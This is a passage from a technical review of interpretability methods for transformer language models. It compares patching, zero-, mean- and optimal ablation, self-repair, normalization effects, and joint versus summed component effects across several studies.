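Khemais also found the pattern in a small transformer trained on a lookup task. The prompt lists pairs of keys and values, then gives a marker and one more token. One marker means that the token is the key to look up, and the other means that the model must first decode it. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP from one format into the other changed the answer in 85% of cases, with a median recovery of 1.043, slightly more than full restoration. Khemais also ablated the weights that produce this output, removing only the directions in which the two formats differed. This ablation was milder than zeroing the whole MLP, and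 it left 57% of the answers in the receiving format correct. Nearly all the wrong answers came from looking up the token without decoding it, so the ablation had damaged the decoding step and left the lookup intact.

### The same circuits in Qwen, patched and zeroed

In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais applied both operations to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open chat model with 28 layers. The test used five pairs of prompts in the Mary-and-John format, each pair with its own two names. The prompts in a pair differed in who gave an item to whom, which reversed the right answer. For the pair that used Mary and John, the logit difference was 8.20 on one prompt and −6.37 on the other.

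For each pair, a greedy search looked among 364 heads and MLP layers for up to six whose clean outputs restored the clean answer when patched into the counterfactual run. Khemais then zeroed the chosen components together on each prompt and let the rest of the model recompute.

| Names | Patch recovery | Dissociation gap | Difference between prompts left after zeroing | Head–MLP interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
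| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 | 0.124 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 | 0.327 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 | No MLP in the circuit |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 | No MLP in the circuit |

The dissociation gap is the absolute difference between the patch recovery and the effect of zeroing the same components on the clean prompt. It ranges from 0.224 to 0.852, so the two measurements always differ. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because Khemais does not state explicitly how the zeroing effect is scaled, and an absolute difference does not show which effect was larger.

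Patching and zeroing differ in the run they modify as well as in the replacement value. The patching is denoising, done in the counterfactual run, while the zeroing is done in the clean run, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between sufficiency and necessity. The search also chose the components for high patch recovery on these same prompts, not for a high zeroing effect, and that selection would tend to widen the gap.

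The difference left after zeroing is more informative, because it can be compared with the result expected in an additive network. In such a network, zeroing a circuit on both prompts removes exactly the difference that patching it would transfer. A circuit with a recovery of 1.000 would leave no difference between the prompts, and one with a recovery of 0.673 would leave 0.327 of it. All five circuits in Qwen leave more than this formula predicts. Patching the six heads found for Anna and Mike transfers the whole answer, yet zeroing them leaves 76% of the original difference. The additive formula cannot explain this, so interactions, self-repair or the normalization must also contribute.

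Khemais measured the interaction between the first head and the first MLP that the search found, in each circuit that contained both. Khemais subtracted the two single effects from the joint effect of zeroing both components, then divided the size of the result by the summed sizes of the single effects. The three values range from 0.066 to 0.327. Each covers only one pair of components in a circuit of six, so we cannot tell from these values how much of the dissociation gap comes from interactions.

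These results come from five prompt pairs, one task and one model, so they cannot establish how large the gap usually is. Nor can the five circuits be treated as repeated measurements of one mechanism, because only one head appears in all of them. Another appears in four, and the other sixteen components appear in at most three. Khemais had fixed four candidate tasks in advance, and this was the only one on which the model clearly preferred the right answer for every pair. Khemais describes the outcome as mixed.

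### The choice of replacement value

An attention head's output on a given prompt is its average over some reference set plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zeroing removes both parts, while mean-ablation removes only the deviation. This would explain why *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found that the two methods agreed most closely in models whose average activations are near zero.

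A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a small number of active "features" out of many thousands. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the attribution of zeroing a feature into a term from the feature's average activation and a covariance term. The average-activation term was larger in 48% of the estimates for GPT-2, 66% for Gemma-2-2B and 83% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the Llama figure rests on only 23 estimates.

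A 2026 experiment by an independent researcher shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find the head that drives it, they ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token. Zeroing head L12H3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a circuit of one head and one feature. But replacing the head's output with its average (mean-ablation) raised the activation by 7%. No head in the layer lowered the activation when mean-ablated, and the largest change was 14%.

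The author attributes the 57% drop to the head never outputting exactly zero in normal use. But the mean-ablation does not show that the head is irrelevant. The averages came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition, so they could preserve part of any signal that the head sends in every sequence. Patching in outputs from other individual prompts might have helped settle this, but the author did not try it. The test covers one model, one layer and one size of autoencoder, and the author warns against relying on the effect sizes, which come from a single run. The two methods did agree when the author ablated L12H6, which reduced a related feature by about 30% under both.

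### Optimal ablation

If different constants give different answers, one option is to look for the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this optimal ablation. They replace a component's output on every prompt of a task with one constant a\*, chosen to minimise the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's:

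a\* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on a random prompt X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a, and L measures how much the two predictions differ. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

The method distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of whatever information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value itself does, either because it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or because it conflicts with what the other components supply. Zero, the average and a\* carry no information about the individual prompt, so all three cause the same amount of deletion. If zero does more damage than a\*, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing.

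They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than a\*. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might take, and each of those constants does at least as much damage as a\*. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, they compared six replacements across all heads and MLP layers. The second column below gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and noising scores. The third gives the damage from a\* as a percentage of the damage from that row's replacement, for the median component.

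| Replacement | Rank correlation with noising | Damage from a\* as a percentage of this damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output on another prompt of the task, chosen at random | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Output on the matching counterfactual prompt (noising) | 1 | 88.9% |

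According to Li and Janson, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component comes from the zeros themselves rather than the missing information. Zeroing also ranks components least like noising does. Both results come from GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero, so the extra damage from the zeros may be smaller in models like Llama.

Calling the excess spoofing also takes a position on what counts as a component's importance, which people can reasonably define in different ways. If later layers rely on a head to add the same constant on every prompt, zeroing the head removes that constant, while optimal ablation can restore it. Li and Janson don't count the loss of the constant as part of the head's importance, because the constant carries no information about the prompt. Someone who wanted to delete the head from the network would have to count that loss.

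Optimal ablation does not make single effects add up to the joint effect, either. The best constants for ablating two components together may differ from the best constants for ablating each alone. If the analyst optimises the constants separately for each set of components, the joint and single effects may therefore use different replacements. Using the same constants throughout avoids this, but the joint ablation may then not be optimal.

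### Zeroing the wrong activations

A zero-ablation score can also be wrong because the code zeroes something other than the intended head. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's twelve heads into one vector, in which each head has its own slice. A matrix called the output projection then mixes the slices into the update that the layer adds to the residual stream. Every entry of that update can contain contributions from all twelve heads, so zeroing a slice of it removes an arbitrary part of the mixture.

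Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effects in GPT-2 small. The model had to continue sequences such as four words, a full stop and the first three words again, where the correct next word is the fourth. Huang scored each of the 144 heads by how much zeroing it lowered the log-probability of that word. The scores from the wrong side of the projection had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

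Huang also tested the correct scores on held-out data, using half of 200 sequences to choose the five top-scoring heads and the other half to evaluate them. On the second half, zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 nats over 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 nats over 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of these 2,000 sets had an average as high as 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly identical on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

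These controls show that the five heads have an unusually large and repeatable effect, but not that they do the copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect almost everything that follows, and the five do not include L5H5, the induction head from the Mary-and-John circuit. Huang therefore subtracted the heads' effect on an unrelated arithmetic task. The remaining advantage was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random sets matched or exceeded it (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, the advantage shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 passed this test, so the failure may be specific to GPT-2 small.

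### When zero is the right replacement

Zeroing is the natural way to test what the network can do without a component. Heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so zeroing one is equivalent to deleting it (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). Mean-ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a constant. Zeroing also counts contributions that patching leaves out. In the opening example, component 1 adds 5 points, but patching registers only 0.5 of them.

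The usual objection to zeroing is that an output of exactly zero never occurred in training, so the later layers' reaction may reveal little about the component's normal role. Huang raises this objection to the study's own results, which were not checked with mean-ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* keeps zeroing but limits what it concludes. It treats a large drop after complete removal as evidence that the model needs the heads, but not as a faithful estimate of their effect. It kept zeroing partly because mean-ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads in early experiments. Li and Subramani, who also zero whole circuits, repeat their main experiments with mean-ablation.

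Unfamiliar values can't be the only problem, though. In Li and Janson's comparison, outputs from other prompts of the task did more excess damage than averages, even though a head actually produces those outputs and may never produce its exact average. A realistic output can still conflict with the outputs of the components around it, leaving the network as a whole in an unrealistic state.

García-Carrasco and colleagues tried both zeros and averages when removing parts of GPT-2 small that it didn't need to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Working backwards from the last layer, they ablated each component in turn and removed it for good if the predictions barely changed. When they set outputs to zero, they could shrink the model by at most about 20%, not counting the embeddings, before accuracy collapsed. When they used average outputs instead, they could replace 142 of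 the 144 heads with constants, and the model still got every answer in the validation set right. Most of those heads therefore matter to this task only because they supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. A zeroing score includes the full effect of removing that constant, while a patch effect leaves it out.

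## When linear attribution and ablation disagree

Direct logit attribution holds all other components at their outputs from the clean run, while ablation lets the later ones recompute. With zero-ablation, the gap between the two scores has a simple form. The logit difference in the clean run is component i's score, aᵢ, plus everything else's contribution. Zeroing the component removes aᵢ and changes the other contributions by some total, Rᵢ, so the single effect is

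E({i}) = aᵢ − Rᵢ.

Rᵢ includes the responses of later heads and MLPs and the change in the final normalization.

With self-repair, Rᵢ is positive and the single effect is smaller than the attribution. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the combined attribution is 2.52 and the joint effect is 0.28, so the rest of the network restores 2.24.

The opposite happens with a component that mainly supplies information to later ones. Its attribution is close to zero, Rᵢ is negative, and the single effect is larger. Both can happen with the same component, and the two parts of Rᵢ may then cancel, so the scores can agree even when later components responded.

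### High attribution without an effect, and the reverse

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found both kinds of disagreement while studying a common mistake, in which a language model working through a 4×4 determinant or an integration by parts writes one plus or minus sign wrongly but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They replayed each model's own solution up to the wrong sign and measured the sign lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus that of the opposite sign. An ablation that lowers the lead therefore makes the wrong sign less likely relative to the correct one.

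They computed direct logit attributions in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. In every case, each layer's head scores summed exactly to the score of its attention output. They then ablated selected heads one at a time. The table gives results from the cases they used to choose which components to study.

| Head | Task | Attribution | Change in sign lead after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
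| Phi-4, L36H33 | Determinants | +2.89 | −0.46; +0.01 when repeated |
| Phi-4, L36H33 | Integration by parts | +3.99 | −0.23; −0.04 when repeated |
| Gemma-3-27B, L60H5 | Integration by parts | About 0 | −1.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B, L60H4 | Integration by parts | −0.01 | +1.36 |

L36H33 has a higher attribution than any other head in the study and any MLP layer in Phi-4. Zeroing it on determinants lowers the lead by at most 0.46 logits, so the rest of the model must restore at least 2.4 of the 2.89 logits attributed to it. Its attribution is therefore a very poor estimate of the effect of removing it.

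Gemma's two heads have almost no attribution but clear effects, in opposite directions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the heads act through later MLPs. On held-out cases the effects were about half as large, at −0.45 and +0.51, but still far from zero. They overlook the −1.01 effect when they say in their summary that ablating a head never causes a loss of more than 0.46 logits. Ranking heads by attribution could not have identified these two reliably, because the attributions of Gemma's late heads are nearly equal.

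### Self-repair in whole layers and single heads

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, in a paper of the same name. They ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, on factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset, replacing each layer's output with outputs from other prompts of the same task. A layer's direct effect on the answer's logit, which excludes any influence through later components, had no clear correlation with the total change in that logit when the layer was ablated. Other layers compensated for the ablated one, and late MLP layers partly erased what earlier components had written.

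The poor correlation might have resulted from removing a whole layer, which is a large disturbance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one head at a time. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of general text. For each token, they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token and how much that logit changed after the ablation. An unrelated output usually adds almost nothing to this logit, so the logit would fall by about the head's direct effect if no other component responded.

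Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads in several models. Since a typical head matters for only a small part of the text, they compared models on the 2% of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect. For many heads in Pythia-1B, an open model, and many later-layer heads in other models, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. This self-repair was incomplete on average, leaving a small but noticeable loss.

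Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M, L22H11 and L20H6, looked repaired on average, but the repair on a single token could be far below or above the head's direct effect. When the repair exceeds the direct effect, the ablation improves the prediction. Another head, L20H14, often had a substantial direct effect with no clear relation to the loss from ablating it. Whole-layer ablation therefore did not cause the poor correlation that McGrath and colleagues found. The variation also rules out a general correction factor, such as assuming that every late head loses 70% of its attribution to self-repair.

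### Repair by the final normalization

Some of the repaired heads in Pythia-1B were in the last layer. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in this model, so no head or MLP comes after them. Only the final normalization does. If the ablation changes its divisor from S to S′ and nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

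A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it reduces the stream's norm. The normalization layer then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. This is why the logit difference in the earlier three-component example fell by 2.75 instead of 3.

Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor while ablating head L11H2 of Pythia-160M on its highest-scoring tokens. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when the replacement came from unrelated text, 99% with mean-ablation and 100% with zero-ablation. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. A small amplification can cause this if the remaining logit is large. For example, if a head contributes 0.2 to a logit of 10 and removing it amplifies the rest by 3%, the logit rises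 to 9.8 × 1.03, or about 10.1.

Across many layers, normalization restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they limited each token's percentage to the range 0 to 100 before averaging. Their introduction describes it as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect. The two shares can differ considerably. If normalization restores 30% of a head's direct effect and later components restore another 30%, normalization accounts for half of the self-repair.

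They traced part of the remaining repair to a few neurons in later MLPs, though the neurons differed between prompts. These neurons normally erase some of what an earlier component writes. When that component is ablated, they stop erasing, which restores part of the logit. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of 1, but ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

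### Counterweights

Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that, in general, self-repair occurs because later components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and ablation releases that opposition. The alternative is that some components stay inactive until the signal disappears and then switch on. An ordinary ablation gives one measurement with the signal and one without it, and both accounts can fit those two measurements. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually to distinguish between the accounts.

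Four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, as in the invented example "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The output measure was the average logit of several spellings of the right verdict minus the average for the wrong verdict. Each model was tested only on pairs it classified correctly, which numbered 478 to 598 depending on the model.

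In each model, one or two MLP neurons had a strong effect on the verdict. These neurons are the core. The dose λ states how much of the difference between the two statements a core neuron still carries. If its activation is a(x) on the statement being tested and a(x′) on the partner, a dose of λ sets it to

m − (λ/2)Δ, where m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its two values, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. Any other replacement value v corresponds to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner.

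| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The statement's own value | +1 | +1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The midpoint, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| An average of 2 over some other set of prompts | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Zero | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Zeroing this neuron does more than remove the distinction between true and false. It moves the activation on the true statement past its value on the false one, and moves the activation on the false statement even further from its value on the true one. The experimenter doesn't control the size of either change. Mean-ablation has a similar problem, because the same distance between the mean and a pair's midpoint is larger relative to the gap between the pair's activations when they are close together.

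### The dose law

With the core held at dose λ, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the verdict. They replaced r's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they held the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the output measure fell. The result, E_r(λ), is a single effect under noising in a model whose core has already been changed. Their proposed law is

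E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The constant own_r is r's contribution when the core is at the midpoint, and the slope γ_r measures how r responds to the core's signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. Each component has the same slope for true and false statements but separate constants for the two.

Mistral's neuron L31.n8773 is a counterweight with a slope of −0.40 and constants of −0.40 and −0.38. By the fitted lines, it works against the right verdict by about 0.8 logits when the core is intact and 0.4 when the core is at the midpoint. Its effect is close to zero once the core has its partner's value. If only the intact and midpoint runs are compared, the neuron appears to restore 0.4 logits, although it works against the right verdict in both.

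A counterweight does not have to oppose the verdict overall. For another Mistral neuron, L24.n4907, the constant is +0.095 and the slope is −0.093. The two nearly cancel in the intact model, so the neuron seems irrelevant there, but it contributes about 0.1 with the core at the midpoint and 0.19 after a full swap. The same straight line describes its behaviour throughout, although it would look like a dormant backup that switches on.

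Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to choose components to test that strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be specific to this selection method. The nonzero slopes show that the 68 components respond to the core, but don't establish that their responses are linear.

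To test whether the responses were linear, they fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A quadratic curve through the same three points reduced the squared error, scaled by measurement uncertainty, to about a sixth of the lines'. But the curvature was small, and adding it typically changed the slopes by only 0.6% to 2.5%. Both new doses lie between doses used for the fit, so the responses there are easier to predict than the response to a more extreme ablation.

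The test therefore supports a smooth, roughly proportional response. It is evidence against the idea that a component stays inactive until some fixed dose and then switches on. It is weaker evidence against abrupt switching within individual prompts, because the fitted points are averages over hundreds of pairs, which could be smooth even if different pairs switched at different doses.

Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1. Only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines beyond a full swap, and the others' responses eventually levelled off. Ordinary ablations often fall outside the −1 to +1 range, so the law doesn't cover all of them. Mean-ablating a core neuron gave doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablation put L9H6 outside the range on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9.

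The experiments on GPT-2 small used those two name movers as the core and exchanged the two names to make the counterfactual. Among the heads tested, the negative name mover L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by L11H2 at −0.13 and L10H2 at −0.08. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of a set of heads before and after patching all three name movers, and the effects of these same three heads changed most, in the same order. L10H1 hardly responded in either experiment. The agreement is useful because the two experiments used different counterfactual sentences.

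The dose scale may also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. They took replacement outputs at random from unrelated text, so the dose would differ from token to token, and with a fixed slope the amount of repair would vary with it. Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this on general text. Their results also do not rule out components that have no connection to a signal until an ablation activates them. Standing opposition is a well-supported explanation for many of the components they tested, but the evidence that it alone explains self-repair is much weaker.

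### What the core share measures

Ahmad and colleagues report that the core accounts for more than half of each model's total effect on the verdict, from 52.7% in Llama to 56.6% in Mistral. To calculate this core share, they add the output measure on true statements to the output measure on false ones, swap the core's activations between the two, and divide the drop in the total by the original total. In Llama, the total falls from 7.78 to 3.67.

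This is the effect of a full swap, at a dose of −1. The swap replaces the core's usual signal with the opposite signal, and every later component can respond to the change. The effect therefore differs from both the loss from deleting the core and the core's direct logit attribution.

Swapping every activation in Llama would give each statement its partner's verdict and move the total from +7.78 to −7.78, a drop of 15.56 logits, or 200% of the original total. The core's 52.7% share therefore does not imply that the other components account for the remaining 47.3%. Swapping the core lowers the total by 4.11 logits, which is about 26% of the full drop. Zhang and Nanda's usual scaling, which divides by the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs, would give this lower figure, and Mistral's 56.6% would become about 28%. The experiment supports either percentage, provided that the reader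 knows whether the denominator is the original total or the full drop.

### Two estimates for normalization

Ahmad and colleagues also estimated that at most 4.5% of the apparent compensation came from the final normalization. The earlier estimate of 30% measures something different, so the two figures don't conflict.

| | Rushing and Nanda | *Every Ablation Is a Dose* |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About 30% on average | At most 4.5% |
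| Intervention | Replace one head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move one or two neurons towards, or past, their values on a partner statement |
| Prompts | General text, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect is highest | Statements to judge true or false |
| Output measure | Logit of the correct next token | Average logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one |
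| Numerator | The part of the head's direct effect that normalization restores | The change in a later neuron's contribution that normalization could produce |
| Denominator | The head's direct effect | The whole observed change in the later neuron's contribution |

The 4.5% is the worst result among three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It comes from a dose of −7, far outside the range the law covers. At a full swap, the highest figure was 0.6%. In half of the comparisons, normalization would have changed the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction.

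Normalization should also matter less in these experiments. Replacing a head's output with an unrelated one tends to shorten the residual stream, whereas a swap inserts an opposing signal and can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to deletions, where they would still hold normalization fixed as a check. The 4.5% is therefore not a correction to the 30%, and an analyst who zeroes a head can't use it to rule out an effect of normalization.

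### From single scores to sets of components

Even if attribution can mislead about one head, it might still help choose a group of components to test together. Agarwal and colleagues used it to choose five MLP layers in each model, then removed the part of their outputs along a direction associated with the sign. The table compares this joint ablation with the single-head ablation that lowered the sign lead most, both on held-out determinant errors.

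| Model | Best single head | Best single MLP layer | Five MLP layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 |

In Qwen, the joint ablation changed which sign the model preferred in 24 of 147 cases, compared with an average of 2.1 for random sets of five layers. Zeroing the best head, or even all the attention heads in layer 77, changed none. The head and MLP ablations differ in both the number of components and the type of ablation, since the heads lost their whole outputs and the MLP layers lost only one direction. Removing whole outputs should make the heads' effects larger, though, so the type of ablation cannot explain why those effects are so small.

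In Qwen, the largest single effect of an MLP layer is a drop of 0.46 logits and the second largest is 0.42, so the five single effects sum to at most 0.46 + 4 × 0.42 = 2.14. The joint effect is 2.52, which makes the interaction term at least 0.38 logits. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by redundancy, with several layers writing the same sign.

Joint ablation did not reveal a decisive set in Phi-4. Removing the sign direction from its five chosen layers lowered the lead by only 0.19 logits on held-out determinants, while random sets of five lowered it by 2.70 on average. Mean-ablating the fifteen MLP layers with the highest attributions lowered it by 1.34, compared with a median lead of 17.8 on these errors. So a set of components with high attributions does not necessarily have a large joint effect either.

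In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use attribution to choose candidate components but test the final set by intervention. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the symbols B and C and measured the difference between its logits for two arbitrary answer words, such as "various" and "successful". The count effect is the change in that difference when the sequence goes from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. Neither answer is correct, so the experiment measures only the model's response to the symbols.

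A head's score is the change in its direct contribution between the two counts. Li and colleagues add these scores to get the attribution of a set, but they do not assume that this sum equals the set's effect, because the final normalization and interactions between later components can be nonlinear. They write the output after ablation as

original output − sum of the heads' scores + residual.

This is true by definition, since the residual is the error in the sum. The proof shows that if the residual changes the count effect by at most ε, the attribution of the set is within ε of its ablation effect. It does not establish that ε is small. How much an error matters also depends on the size of the count effect. An error of 0.1 would be 42% of the effect with all the Bs first (0.239), but only 5% with all the Cs first (1.965).

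Their procedure starts with the 192 of 384 heads that have the largest attributions. It tests these one at a time to narrow them to 48, then builds a set of up to twelve by adding whichever head most improves the set's combined score for removal and recovery. Removal is the proportion of the count effect that disappears when the set is zeroed. Recovery measures how closely patching in the heads' average outputs from the other count restores the effect, with a penalty for overshooting. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

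| Order of symbols | Heads in the set | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 2% to 7% of the count effect, so the chosen heads have an unusually large influence as a set.

Li and colleagues also built sets of the same sizes by ranking heads on how much of the count effect each restored when patched alone. They scored these sets jointly, adding removal and recovery for a maximum of 2. For the three orders that needed more than one head, the sets scored 1.29, 1.70 and 1.52, compared with 1.41, 1.83 and 1.69 for the jointly chosen sets. The heads with the best individual patch effects therefore did not make the best set, although the comparison somewhat favours joint selection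 because that procedure searches for a high combined score.

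## Joint and summed effects in four other models

Li and colleagues scored whole sets of heads because individual scores did not reliably predict how well heads would work together. Four other studies from 2026 ablated components both singly and together, in models that have little in common: transformers that sort lists, a model of gene activity in cells, a classifier for particle physics, and a chat model. All but the sorting study also compare the joint effects with the single ones. The natural measure for this is

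ratio = joint effect ÷ sum of the single effects.

The effects are additive when the ratio is 1, superadditive when it is above 1, and subadditive when it is below 1. The ratio for the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small was 1.9.

### What can move the ratio

Backup heads raise the ratio of joint to summed effects above 1, as in an OR gate, because much of the damage appears only when all the interchangeable heads are ablated.

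Serial dependence lowers the ratio of joint to summed effects below 1, because the sum counts a shared route once for each head on it. If a signal can reach the output only through two heads in sequence, zeroing either head removes the whole signal, and the ratio is 0.5. With three heads in sequence, the ratio is 0.33.

Saturation can have the same result. If one ablation reduces accuracy to zero, a second cannot reduce it further, even if it would cause a large drop on its own.

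When two components carry the same information, the ratio of their joint effect to their summed effects is above 1 if later layers need only one copy, and below 1 if they need both, as in an AND gate.

Researchers use the word "redundancy" for both patterns. Agarwal and colleagues used it for MLP layers whose joint effect exceeded the sum, while three of the four studies here use it when the joint effect falls short. The difference matters in practice because adding up single effects underestimates the joint damage when the ratio of joint to summed effects is above 1 and overestimates it when the ratio is below 1. Knowing whether the ratio is above or below 1 is not enough to identify the mechanism.

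### Transformers that sort lists

In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of integers. Each has four layers, with four heads and an MLP per layer, for 20 components in total. The training lists had three to seven numbers. Ye tested each model on longer lists, at a length where it sorted some but not all of them correctly, and counted a list as correct only if every number was in its place.

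Ye examined whether the size of a component's gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the component's weights, indicates how much the component matters. Ye ranked the components by gradient and by the accuracy lost when mean-ablating each one alone. Ye called a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by lost accuracy, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranked at least six places lower.

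Ye then ablated the top two heads of each category together. In a sorting model that got 65.0% of the longer lists right, ablating two Hidden Heroes lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while ablating two Gradient Bloats raised it by 3.5. In a model trained to reverse lists, accuracy was 35.5% before ablation and fell by 35 points without the Heroes and by 27 without the Bloats.

Ye does not report how much accuracy drops when each of these heads is ablated alone, so the joint effects can't be compared with a sum. The categories can't be used to recover the single effects, because they are based on ranks and not sizes. For example, the component with the largest gradient counts as a Bloat even if its single effect is the seventh largest of the 20. The 27-point drop in the reversing model may mean that each head compensates when the other is ablated, or that ablating either one alone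 does considerable damage. The 35-point drop leaves almost no correct answers, so saturation could be hiding further damage.

Ye also ablated two to four Bloats together in each of nine sorting models and tested the models on lists of the lengths used in training. The results ranged from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 39, with an average loss of 2.9. These figures don't yield a ratio either, because Ye measured the single effects on the longer lists.

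Even with the single effects, a ratio would be hard to interpret, because the joint effect on accuracy can exceed the sum of the single effects even when the effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose the right number leads its nearest rival by 2 logits, and each of four heads contributes 0.6 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1.4, so the answer stays right, but removing all four leaves −0.4, so the answer is wrong. Each single effect on accuracy is therefore zero, while the joint effect is total.

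If the lead were only 0.5, the same four heads would look subadditive, because removing any one of them would make the answer wrong. Over a whole test set, the ratio depends on how many answers have narrow leads and how many have wider ones. An accuracy ratio above 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that heads back each other up. Repeating the ablations and measuring logit differences would be a better test.

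### A model of single cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that treats genes as tokens and was trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. The components are sparse-autoencoder features. A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), describes how to zero a feature. The experimenter encodes a layer's activations with the autoencoder, sets the feature to zero, decodes, and adds only the resulting change in the decoded output to the original activations. This keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the measured effect.

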